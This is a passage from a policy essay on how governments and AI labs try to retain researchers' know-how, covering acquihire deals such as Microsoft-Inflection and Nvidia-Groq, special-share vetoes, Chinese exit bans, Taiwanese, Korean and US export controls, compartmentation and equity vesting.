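Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few users in Britain, and Inflection had not managed to increase their number or keep it steady. Pi was supposed to stand out for its emotional intelligence, but competitors told the CMA that they saw little threat in this, and they could easily have copied the features if users had come to value them. Inflection had also begun to plan a business selling models to other companies. None of the potential customers who had looked at the models found them more attractive than what established suppliers offered.

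The reasoning is sensible for a competition regulator, but it would do little to reassure a government that held a special share, because a lab can have valuable know-how and hardly any customers. If a foreign company hired the team of a small British lab that had made an important advance in training methods, the CMA might clear the deal for the same reasons it cleared Microsoft's. The decision also came late, more than five months after the team started working at Microsoft.

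### National security review of assets

Another British law, the National Security and Investment Act 2021, lets ministers review and block certain acquisitions that may threaten national security, whether or not they affect competition. It covers assets as well as companies. It defines assets to include ideas, information and techniques that have economic value, and gives trade secrets, source code and algorithms as examples.

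That sounds broad enough to cover know-how, but the buyer must also acquire a right or interest in the asset that lets it use the asset or control how others use it. A licence like Inflection's gives the buyer such a right, whereas a job contract gives an employer a right to a researcher's work, which is not obviously a right in what she knows. Her old lab can't transfer her skill, and her resignation doesn't give her new employer any right to the lab's trade secrets.

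The act therefore probably doesn't cover know-how that moves only because people change jobs. A minister would have a better argument if the old lab had signed a waiver promising never to sue over its secrets. That would in effect let the new employer use them, and a court might treat that permission as a right. But Inflection's waiver was narrower, covering claims about soliciting and hiring its staff.

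### The American argument over assets

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies in the United States to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before a large acquisition, then wait while the agencies review it. The threshold in 2026 is $133.9 million, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026), and team hires now cost far more than that. The prices below come mostly from a U.S. Senate letter (2026) that Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal and Ron Wyden sent to the two agencies in February. The last column gives the part of each deal that the start-up or its owners had to agree to.

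| Deal | Reported price | What needed the start-up's or its owners' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Licence and waiver |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | More than $2 billion | Licence |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | More than $14 billion | Sale of a 49% stake |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Licence |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $17 billion or $20 billion | Licence |

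Companies that make these deals often don't notify anyone. The act applies when someone acquires "assets or stock", as Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* explains, and the companies say they have acquired neither. An employer doesn't own its employees, so it can't sell them. A non-exclusive licence leaves the owner with everything it had before, including the right to license the technology to others. "[The parties'] view is they don't have to file with us at all," FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026).

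Ferguson said in January that no single rule could settle when a talent deal becomes an acquisition, but some of his staff have taken a firmer view. A senior FTC official considered the deals clearly to be asset acquisitions (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*). A week later, the agency's top antitrust official said they appeared designed solely to avoid merger reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*).

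The senators called the deals "de facto mergers". They cited a federal rule under which the agencies must ignore any device companies use to avoid notification and apply the law to the substance of the transaction. The rule would help if a company had disguised a purchase of assets as something else, but it doesn't settle whether a team with a licence is an asset.

The agencies could try to settle that by changing their rules. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), issued with the Justice Department in March, describes deals that leave a start-up "intact but not competitively viable". The agencies asked whether the current rules adequately cover licensing agreements and team hires. A group of state attorneys general answered that companies should have to disclose more about such deals at the start, according to the law firm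 Haynes Boone.

A new rule would be hard to draft because companies grant non-exclusive licences all the time. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) warned that a loose definition could produce a flood of notifications about ordinary business. NetChoice (2026), a technology industry group, argued that the agencies would exceed their legal authority if they widened the duty to notify through informal "clarifications". The FTC was aiming to propose new rules by the end of 2026, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted that any rule could take effect only after a public comment period and further steps.

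According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review*, the agencies can also challenge a deal that nobody had to report, even after it has closed, though they rarely do. They would use section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bans acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. NAAG argues that this law suits team hires because it concerns a deal's likely future effects. In a 1974 case, the Supreme Court held that a coal producer's past sales overstated its importance because it had already committed most of its reserves. NAAG suggests that an AI start-up's tiny sales may instead understate what its team might have built. But NAAG accepts that a team hire may speed up innovation, and that a start-up might have failed anyway. Section 7 also applies only to acquisitions of stock or assets, so the government would face the same dispute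 about what an asset is.

The closest thing to a test case is Nvidia's deal with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder, its president and other staff. The Justice Department soon opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid review, and has sent it a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Reuters gives the price as $17 billion, while Warren and Blumenthal (2026) give $20 billion in a March letter to Nvidia's chief executive. The department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. Nvidia has described the deal as an example of the American system working as it should.

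Despite the inquiry, Nvidia has since agreed to pay the AI start-up Poolside $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence, offer jobs to 109 of its staff and invest another $1 billion in what remains of the company, according to TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*. Poolside's three founders are staying, and the company told its investors that the deal was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire".

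An American rule on team hires would give a special shareholder some useful early warning. Ferguson told MLex that the FTC may not learn of these deals until they are complete, when they are hard to reverse. But the agencies would still be assessing effects on competition, as the CMA does.

### A veto triggered by a team transfer

The CMA's decision is useful to someone drafting a special share because it treats a team as part of a business. A standard ownership veto covers the disposal of important assets, and a lab could argue that granting a non-exclusive licence is not a disposal. The drafter could avoid that argument by adding team transfers to the list of events that need consent.

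A team transfer could be defined by continuity. The lab would need consent for any agreement that helps another company continue a substantial part of the lab's research with the lab's former staff. This definition describes the harm accurately and is hard to avoid by changing the form of the deal, but it can be uncertain whether a deal meets it. The CMA relied partly on Microsoft's internal documents from the weeks after the deal, which it had legal powers to demand. A special shareholder would have to decide before the deal and normally could not make the hiring company hand over anything.

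The alternative is to count people. Suppose a lab and the government agree on a list of 60 key researchers, and the lab needs consent for any agreement with a company that has hired, or plans to hire, 15 of them within a year. Both sides would know when consent was required, but a rival could avoid the requirement by hiring 14. A list made up mostly of founders and executives would also have missed the Poolside deal, in which the founders stayed and Nvidia made offers to 109 others.

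A trigger that counts only people who have left would not have applied in time at Inflection, because Microsoft obtained its waiver before it made the offers, when nobody had yet gone. A consent right over the waiver would have applied in time. It is also the simplest term to write, because a company has few innocent reasons to accept money from a competitor in return for not objecting to the loss of its staff.

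A waiver is an act of the company, so an ownership veto can cover it, just as it can cover a licence or an agreement to lend each other staff. But Inflection's shareholders also signed the waiver, and a veto over the company's acts would not stop them from giving up their own claims. The government would need a separate promise from the shareholders to prevent that.

### What happens if the government refuses

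If a government had held a special share in Inflection with all these rights and had refused consent in March 2024, Microsoft would have had no licence and no waiver. It could still have offered jobs to everyone at Inflection, and they could still have resigned.

If Inflection had refused, the hires would have been riskier. Suleyman was running Inflection while Microsoft negotiated with it, and a chief executive who helps a competitor recruit his own staff may be breaking his duties to the company. Inflection might have sued him, and Microsoft for encouraging him. Its former staff would also have had to avoid using Inflection's code and trade secrets in their new jobs, which would have been difficult for people continuing the same work. Microsoft evidently took these risks seriously, since it paid to remove them and would not send out the offers until it had.

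A cautious company might therefore give up, or hire five people instead of most of the staff. Even the smaller hire would be a success for the veto, because five people carry only part of a team's know-how. But a determined company could go ahead, and xAI's failure against OpenAI suggests that the hiring company's liability for what the new staff bring with them would be limited. The legal risk is even lower for a company in a country whose courts would ignore an American judgment.

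The veto might also leave everyone worse off. If the government refuses the licence and the staff leave anyway, the investors lose the payment and are left with a company that has code and chips but few people who understand them. A company can suffer after such a deal even when the buyer pays, as Scale AI did. Within weeks of Meta hiring its chief executive and buying a stake in the company, Scale cut 200 employees and stopped working with 500 contractors. Google, Scale's largest customer, cut ties, as did many others, because they now regarded Scale as part of a competitor. Investors in a lab with a special share would know that a refusal could cost them billions, and would press the government hard to consent.

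The government would then have a reason to bargain. Because it could still withhold the licence the buyer wants, it could consent on condition that, for example, the technology stays in the country or the buyer accepts a special share of its own. Such conditions are probably the most that a veto can achieve once a team has decided to leave.

### Noam Shazeer's two moves

Even when a team hire succeeds, the buyer may not keep the people for long. Noam Shazeer had left Google to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI. In August 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired him back, along with his co-founder and part of their team. The deal cost Google more than $2 billion, according to Axios. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026.

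Shazeer had stayed for about 22 months. If the whole sum had been for him alone, Google would have paid roughly $90 million a month, but it also got the licence and the other people. He may have been worth it. Google still has whatever he contributed to its models, and his colleagues kept what they learned from him, but Google lost his judgement about what to try next when he left.

He is only one person, and people notice him because he left. Others who joined large companies through team hires may stay for a decade. Bonuses and shares that pay out over several years give them a reason to.

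Google wanted a licence from Character.AI when it hired Shazeer in 2024, so a government with a special share in Character.AI could have refused the licence or set conditions on it. OpenAI needed no agreement with Google when it hired him in 2026, so there was no agreement for a government to block. Conditions on the 2024 licence would not have helped much either, because Google could have promised to keep offering Shazeer a job but not that he would stay.

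## Governments that restrict the people: China, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States

A competition regulator can block a licence between two companies, but it can't order a researcher to stay. Some governments restrict researchers directly, by refusing to let them leave the country or by punishing them for sharing what they know with foreigners. In 2026 China reportedly barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while it reviewed the company's sale to Meta, which it then blocked.

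### Manus

Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research with little human help. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing and announced in July 2025 that it had moved to Singapore. Gordon (2026), in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, suggests that one reason may have been American rules that largely bar investment in Chinese AI and restrict sales of advanced chips to China. In December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying the company for about $2 billion. Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

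The Chinese government said in January that it would look into Meta's acquisition of Manus. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, who were both based in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), which relies on a *Financial Times* report with three anonymous sources. eWeek's *Manus Founders Blocked From Leaving China Over $2B Meta Acquisition* (2026) reports that they could still travel within the country.

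On 27 April the commission prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus in a one-line statement and told all the parties to withdraw. It gave no reasons, as the Associated Press reported in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta said the deal had complied fully with the law, but it chose not to contest the order, according to Stanciuc's *'Independent company'* (2026). By then Manus's employees had joined Meta's AI team, and its investors had reportedly received their money.

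Undoing the deal took several months. In June Meta cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were seeking $1 billion towards buying the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). Early investors, including Tencent, joined a plan to buy it for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reported that Manus's parent company said on 8 October that it was independent again and had raised more than $500 million. It is unclear from that report whether Xiao and Ji may leave China.

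The April order worked like an ownership veto, except that the government issued it four months after the purchase. The seller was in Singapore and the buyer in California, so China had limited means of enforcing the order against either. Keeping the founders in China probably helped, because Meta had bought the company largely for its people and two of the most important could not come to work. Meta also earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, which gave it another reason to comply, so it is unclear from this case how much the exit bans achieved by themselves.

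It is also unclear how much know-how came back. Manus had to delete some user data created since 29 December, but Meta's engineers keep what they learned from their new colleagues. The published order concerned the acquisition and not anyone's job, so a Manus engineer in Singapore who preferred to stay at Meta could presumably have done so.

The business itself seems to have survived well. According to AsiaOne, its annualised revenue reportedly grew from $100 million at the time of the purchase to about $500 million by June.

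### Travel limits on Chinese AI staff

China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, heads of state-owned companies and some university researchers. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek also needed approval to go abroad. In September it reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval, even for a short holiday. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) covers both reports. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that this was not a blanket ban and that the list of people would grow. It isn't known whether every listed person's family faces the same rule.

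A separate regulation, State Council Order No. 841, took effect on 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives an English translation. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other central departments may bar a Chinese citizen from leaving if two conditions hold:

- She has violated rules on export control, technology imports and exports, or similar matters.
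- The violation may endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

The same article sets terms of six months to three years for certain other offences, such as getting travel documents by fraud, but no term for technology violations.

Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, stress that the authorities can't bar someone under this article solely because of her occupation or employer. A columnist quoted in Asia Times (2026) reads "may endanger" as letting the authorities act before any harm is done. That seems right, but "may" applies only to the danger, and the violation must already have happened.

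This makes the reported travel approvals hard to explain. A DeepSeek engineer who needs permission to attend a conference in Vancouver hasn't necessarily violated anything, so the approvals can't rest on Article 4 alone. They may rest on older powers or on instructions to employers. According to CNA's *'No problem at all'* (2026), analysts think the new regulation mostly writes down existing practice but also gives the authorities more power over sensitive travel. By 6 November, the Japanese consultancy Timewell (2026) had found no detailed rules for applying the technology provision and no reported use of it.

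China's export rules, which are also expanding, determine what counts as a violation. Rules on overseas investment that took effect in July are unusually specific about how tacit knowledge moves. They forbid investors to transfer prohibited or restricted technology by sending technical staff abroad, organising people to work in another country, or giving technical guidance or training across borders, according to Washinmura's *Following Manus Controversy, China Issues New Strict Regulations on Outbound Investment* (2026). A company that moved its engineers from Beijing to Singapore, as Manus did, would now have to consider whether the move itself was an illegal export.

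In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, because the controls would cover transfers of the underlying technology, not access to a service.

Suppose a researcher who trains models at DeepSeek gets an offer from a lab in London. If the proposal takes effect, explaining a controlled training method to her new colleagues could be an unlicensed export. Song and Guan already advise Chinese companies to review such moves in advance, and they warn that a conversation may count as a transfer. If she joins another Chinese lab instead, none of these rules restricts what she can share there.

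### Taiwan

Taiwan's controls grew out of fear that China would obtain Taiwanese chip technology. The government's list of "national core key technologies" includes making chips at 14 nanometres or below. Being on the list has legal consequences under two laws that the legislature amended in 2022.

Taiwan's National Security Act makes it a crime, punishable by five to 12 years in prison, to take or disclose trade secrets in listed technologies for the benefit of a foreign country, China or an organisation that either controls. Under the law on relations with mainland China, people who work on a listed technology with enough government funding need permission to visit the mainland. This requirement normally continues for three years after they leave the job.

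The best-known recent dispute involves a move to the United States. Lo Wei-jen retired as a senior vice-president of the chip manufacturer TSMC in July 2025, after 21 years there, and then joined Intel, a competitor. TSMC sued him that November, relying on his employment contract, a non-compete agreement and the trade secrets law. TSMC said he had told the company he was going to an academic institution, and that he had kept asking for briefings on advanced processes after moving to a strategy role that did not involve running research.

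TSMC argued that Lo was very likely to use or disclose its secrets at Intel. That resembles the inevitable disclosure argument that California's courts reject, although TSMC also had a signed non-compete. Prosecutors treated the matter as a possible national security offence and searched Lo's homes within days of the suit. Intel said it had no reason to believe the allegations.

Taiwan's travel rule could not have stopped him from joining Intel, because it covers visits to mainland China. Only the non-compete restricted the job itself. Taiwanese law limits an employee's non-compete to two years and requires the employer to pay at least half the employee's salary during that time. Criminal law can apply more broadly, but prosecutors have to show that someone took or disclosed a secret, as prosecutors did in Linwei Ding's case. Taiwanese prosecutors had stronger evidence in August 2025, when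 they charged three engineers under the National Security Act over TSMC's 2-nanometre process. One had left TSMC for the local branch of a Japanese equipment supplier and allegedly got former colleagues to let him photograph confidential files.

### South Korea

South Korea relies more on contracts. Under a 2022 law on "national high-tech strategic industries", which include semiconductors, displays and batteries, a company that holds a protected technology can ask the government to designate some of its staff as specialists. The company can then sign contracts that bar them from joining a foreign competitor for an agreed period. If it fears a leak abroad, it can also apply for information about a specialist's travel into and out of the country.

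This restriction is narrower than an exit ban, because the specialist may still go on holiday abroad or take a foreign job in another field. It also requires her signature. A company can make it hard for her to refuse, but a court can still review the agreement. South Korean courts consider an employee's seniority, the length of the restriction, and whether she got anything in return.

South Korean courts can also enforce an ordinary non-compete that does not rest on the 2022 law. A researcher who had worked on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on, left SK hynix in July 2022 and later joined its American rival Micron. He had promised not to work for a competitor for two years. In February 2024 a Seoul court ordered him to stop working for Micron and set a penalty of 10 million won, about $7,500, for each day he disobeyed.

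The order was severe for one person, but it came 19 months into a 24-month restriction. Micron could easily have afforded the penalty.

An older law punishes people who leak industrial technology. Sending a national core technology abroad carries at least three years in prison and, since July 2025, a fine of up to 6.5 billion won. Like Taiwan's criminal law, it requires evidence about particular information. The Korean contracts also cover skill, but they only restrict moves to foreign competitors. A specialist at Samsung can move to SK hynix without breaching such a contract, though she may have signed a separate non-compete.

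### Deemed exports

The United States generally lets its researchers travel and take foreign jobs, but it controls what they may share and, in one industry, what work they may do.

American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Showing the person a technical drawing or explaining it in conversation can count as a release. If sending the technology to China would require a licence, an employer needs one before showing it to a Chinese engineer in Texas. The requirement ends if the engineer becomes a US permanent resident or citizen, and refugees are exempt.

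The employer has to comply even if the employee never intends to leave. Without a licence, the company has to keep her away from certain files and meetings, which can produce something like compartmentation. This limits what she can later take with her, including the tacit knowledge she would have picked up by working on the project.

The rule can also have a small effect on a move to a domestic rival. The new employer needs its own licence before giving her controlled technology, and may have to wait for it. But her old employer can't use the requirement to stop her from leaving, and the rule doesn't restrict a colleague with an American passport who makes the same move.

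For AI, the important gap in the list of controlled technology is training methods. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most capable closed models, but not the methods for training them. That May it announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Technology for designing or making some chips remained controlled, but as the rules stood after May 2025, a lab generally needed no licence to teach a Chinese employee in San Francisco how to train a language model.

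### The rule on US persons

The second American tool restricts individuals. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips at factories in China, even when no American equipment was involved. The term covers US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, as well as anyone in the United States. Support includes servicing a machine or arranging its delivery, so an American engineer in Wuhan could break the rule by doing her normal job without a licence.

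The restriction worked very quickly, and neither xAI nor Waymo got a court order nearly as fast. The department published it on 7 October, and it took effect on 12 October. The Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The American suppliers Lam Research and KLA pulled staff out of the memory manufacturer YMTC, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura told its American engineers to stop development work.

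China's chip industry carried on after American staff stopped work there. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. SMIC already had the relevant experience before the rule and had bought a lot of foreign equipment, so its success is weak evidence of how much the loss of American staff slowed it down. Some people also changed their status to fit the rule. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, had been an American citizen, but the company's report for 2024 listed him as Chinese.

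In October 2023 the department exempted people who work for companies based in the United States or many allied countries. The rule now applies mainly to Americans employed by Chinese companies.

The 2022 US rule does not cover frontier AI research in general. Under guidance from May 2025, US persons may need a licence to help a China-based company train a model if they know the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An American who leaves a San Francisco lab to work on an ordinary chatbot in Beijing would fall outside that guidance. The government could go further, because it already used the 2022 rule to restrict a whole category of skilled work without proving that anyone took a secret.

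### Who is covered, and for how long

| Control | Who it covers | How long it lasts | Must anyone pay her? | Does it catch a move to a domestic rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: exit ban for technology violations | Chinese citizens who broke export or technology rules | No fixed term | No | No |
| China: reported travel approval | Selected AI and chip staff, and some relatives | Unknown | No known requirement | No |
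| Taiwan: approval for visits to mainland China | People who work on core technologies with enough government funding | The job and normally three years afterwards | No | No |
| South Korea: specialist contracts | Designated staff who sign | The agreed period | Courts consider whether she got something in return | No |
| United States: deemed exports | Foreign nationals without permanent residence or refugee status | While the technology needs a licence | No | Only if the new job also involves controlled technology |
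| United States: US-persons rule | Citizens, permanent residents and people in the country, with exemptions | While the rule is in force | No | No |

Nearly all of these controls are based on national borders, so they are poorly suited to the departures that labs complain about most. A government that wants to keep a lab's methods out of another country may not mind a move between two domestic labs. But a foundation with a special share may care which lab is ahead, and none of the six controls would have stopped John Jumper from leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic.

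Private restrictions fill part of that gap in Asia. Mainland China and Taiwan both allow non-competes of up to two years if the employer pays for them. Unlike garden leave, state controls usually don't compensate researchers for the jobs they couldn't take.

### The right to leave

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A government may limit this right by law when necessary for national security or a few other purposes. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the covenant, said in 1999 that a restriction must be proportionate and the least intrusive option that would work. In an example that closely fits AI researchers, the committee said a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets.

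South Korea and the United States are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and Taiwan has written it into domestic law. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it, so the UN Human Rights Committee has no formal authority over China's exit bans.

The Chinese government presents its new regulation as a protection for travellers. In China Daily's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026), a police university professor cites its risk warnings and clearer ways to seek a remedy. Song and Guan deny that the rules are meant to tighten restrictions on movement. The regulation does require the authorities to give anyone they ban written reasons and tell them how to challenge the ban.

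However, they may withhold that notice if it could affect national security. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, objected that a person might then not know about the decision and would have no realistic chance of asking a court to review it. Officials are likely to invoke national security in technology cases, so a person might learn of the decision only at the airport, without being given any reasons to contest.

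The restrictions on relatives are even harder to defend, because a researcher's ten-year-old son doesn't know how to train a model. They make sense mainly as leverage, since a researcher whose family is at home has a strong reason to come back from a conference. The government appears to bar researchers themselves as well, which weakens any argument that restricting relatives is a milder alternative.

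Taiwan's travel rule is easier to justify because it concerns one destination and expires. South Korean specialists can go anywhere, and the American rules don't stop anyone from leaving. But the American rules can make the right to leave less useful, because an American chip engineer may emigrate to China but can't work in her field there unless she gives up her citizenship or gets a licence.

### Nationality

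Deemed export rules treat colleagues differently according to nationality. Two engineers may have the same training and work side by side, yet only one may be allowed to join a meeting. The government defends the rules on the grounds that nationality gives some indication of where a person may eventually work, that licences are available, and that permanent residence removes the restriction.

Nationality is a weak predictor of what an individual will do. A judge acquitted Linwei Ding of espionage even though he had stolen files, and most of the people the deemed export rule covers have stolen nothing. A Chinese engineer may also wait many years for permanent residence, while the rule doesn't apply to an American with a much better offer from a Chinese company.

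Overcautious employers can make matters worse. Many would rather exclude a foreigner than work out which files she may see, although American law generally forbids them to reject workers because of citizenship unless another law requires it. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export-compliance checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

China's exit ban also depends on nationality, since Article 4 applies only to Chinese citizens. The Thai news site RYT9 cites a Kyodo report that the ban covers Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies. A foreign lab with an office in Beijing could therefore have American staff who may travel to headquarters and Chinese staff who may not.

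### Whether talent leaves sooner

An exit ban works best against someone who is already important and still in the country, which gives ambitious people a reason to leave before they become important. Bloomberg made this point about China's travel limits in a September report, according to InternetUA's summary. Gordon expects some Chinese founders to set up abroad from the start. Gao advised people in China to leave while they still could.

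The danger is probably greatest among students and junior researchers. No government can list everyone who might turn out to be brilliant in ten years, and a 23-year-old who goes abroad for a doctorate takes little know-how with her. The loss comes later, when she builds her career somewhere else, and a count of the secrets the restriction protected would not include it.

There are reasons to doubt that many will leave. Family, friends and language tie most people to a place, and China now has leading labs and plenty of money for start-ups. Manus raised more than $500 million within seven months of the reported bans on its founders. Many of China's best AI specialists have also learned their trade at Chinese companies since ChatGPT appeared, without needing to go abroad.

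The funding is evidence only about investors, though, who can back a company without fearing for their own freedom to travel. Order No. 841 is also too recent for anyone to measure its effect on migration. A useful test would follow students who were about to choose between a Chinese and a foreign doctorate when the restrictions became public, and compare them with students in fields the restrictions don't cover. The results would still be hard to interpret because American visa policy affects the same choice, and a student who fears being unable to leave China may also be unable to enter the country where she wants to study.

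## Measures that can stand beside an ownership veto

State controls on people miss most moves between labs in the same country. A lab and the holder of a special share can use other measures that leave people free to travel and change jobs. They can limit what each person knows or can copy, make it worthwhile to stay, use contracts, and attach duties to the share itself. Most of these measures work only if they are in place before a researcher decides to leave.

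### Limiting what one person knows or can copy

*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites five people who say that, for years, anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their job, because the company kept most of its code in one repository. The repository's complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search all of it. OpenAI says it keeps the weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls.

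Compartmentation limits which staff have access to sensitive work. While OpenAI was developing its first reasoning model, project staff could discuss it only with cleared colleagues, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that parts of OpenAI's offices are now "tented spaces" behind turnstiles. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

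*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, shows how strict a lab could be by setting out five levels of protection, based partly on the judgement of 20 experts. It illustrates them with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has a recipe for training models with much less computing power, and Chen needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data. RAND was thinking mainly of spies and hackers, but the last column of the table applies the example to Chen's resignation.

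| RAND level | How Chen gets her answer | What she knows if she resigns |
|---|---|---|
| None | A colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The whole recipe, with a copy on her laptop |
| 1 | She opens the other team's files | The whole recipe |
| 2 | The other team's leader sends her a summary | The summary |
| 3 | A cleared researcher writes a summary without the methods, and the transfer triggers an alert | The summary |
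| 4 | Two people must approve the summary, and her copy carries a unique mark | The summary, and the lab can trace a leaked copy to her |
| 5 | A security officer checks the summary, and staff hand it over on a storage device | The summary, but not the names of the people who know the recipe |

What Chen can remember changes a lot between levels 1 and 2 but hardly at all after that. The higher levels make it harder for her to get round the rules. A lab worried about what honest people remember therefore gets most of the benefit at level 2, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider cheap. At level 3, staff begin to notice the restrictions. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a lab works, with limits on foreign travel, compulsory holidays so that a stand-in can spot misconduct, and possibly on-site housing.

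Compartmentation doesn't limit what the recipe's developers know, and whoever leads a training run has to know something about every part of it. The levels also rely heavily on expert opinion. Nobody seems to have measured how much less knowledge people take when they leave a lab that uses compartments, though the British scientists who returned from Los Alamos with gaps in their knowledge are some evidence that compartmentation helps.

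The main drawback is slower research. Chen may choose worse data because she has seen only a summary, and a safety researcher may miss a danger that is obvious only to someone who can see two projects at once. Security also takes staff away from other work. In August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. Will DePue, who had resigned from OpenAI that April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

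An AI assistant that can read every team's files can undo a lab's compartments, because it may answer a question with material the person asking isn't allowed to see. Prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer, charged in October with planting a recording device in a conference room, also used an internal AI tool to find out about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He has pleaded not guilty. A lab with compartments has to give its AI agents the same access limits as the people who use them.

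Access logs and exit checks cost much less than compartments, but labs have often run them too late. xAI found Xuechen Li's copying ten days after his last day. In October 2026 OpenAI told a court that a former employee had sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts before returning to Apple. He allegedly sent some just after midnight on his final day, 2 June. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026), OpenAI said it learned of this from a forensic investigation prompted by Apple's lawsuit. Apple said it could not find any confidential OpenAI information.

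If OpenAI's account is right, a check on the day he gave notice would have missed those last files. A lab would do better to cut off access to sensitive files when someone resigns, search the previous few months of logs straight away, and search again after the last day, though this still wouldn't catch someone who photographs the screen.

Labs can also limit what they publish. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher review of papers and a six-month embargo on some of its generative AI research. Nolan reported that researchers at the data firm Zeki think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for scientists. The AlphaFold 2 paper has 29 named authors, 13 of whom have since left. The embargo can't explain all of those departures, since some may have come before it and DeepMind also moved many of the authors to other projects. But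 a lab that stops its scientists from publishing may drive some of them to a rival, which then gains much more than it would have learned from the withheld papers.

### Making it worthwhile to stay

In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left. OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta three, according to Zeki's data. In the third quarter of 2026, DeepMind hired about two for each one who left.

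These ratios depend on hiring as much as on retention. A lab that lost 100 people would match Anthropic's ratio if it hired 2,200 and DeepMind's if it hired 200. Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction. Anthropic's technical staff grew by about 152% a year, so at 22 hires per departure, the number who left in a year was about 7% of the number employed at the start. The same calculation for OpenAI, which grew by 97% a year, gives about 21%. Both results are rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025, but Anthropic seems to have retained its staff better than OpenAI.

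Shares may be part of the reason staff leave. DeepMind staff told Nolan that shares in companies that had not yet gone public were drawing people to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so its staff should find it easier to sell them. People who have sold their shares have less reason to stay. Li allegedly copied xAI's code on the day he received the last of about $7 million for his shares.

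Labs usually grant shares that vest over several years, so an employee who leaves early loses the shares she has not yet earned. Suppose a researcher has a $40 million grant that vests evenly over four years. If she leaves after one year, she gives up $30 million. A rival can replace that with $30 million of its own shares, which is 0.006% of the value of a $500 billion company. Vesting therefore raises the cost of hiring her and may deter a small company, but a leading lab can afford it.

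Vesting also penalises people who leave for a university, a government or a safety organisation. An employer can avoid that by taking shares only from people who join a competitor. Courts in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, have upheld such terms. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), a partnership withheld money from former partners who competed with it. The Delaware Supreme Court enforced the term as an ordinary contract, without asking whether it was reasonable, because the partners remained free to compete if they accepted the loss (Richards, Layton & Finger, 2025).

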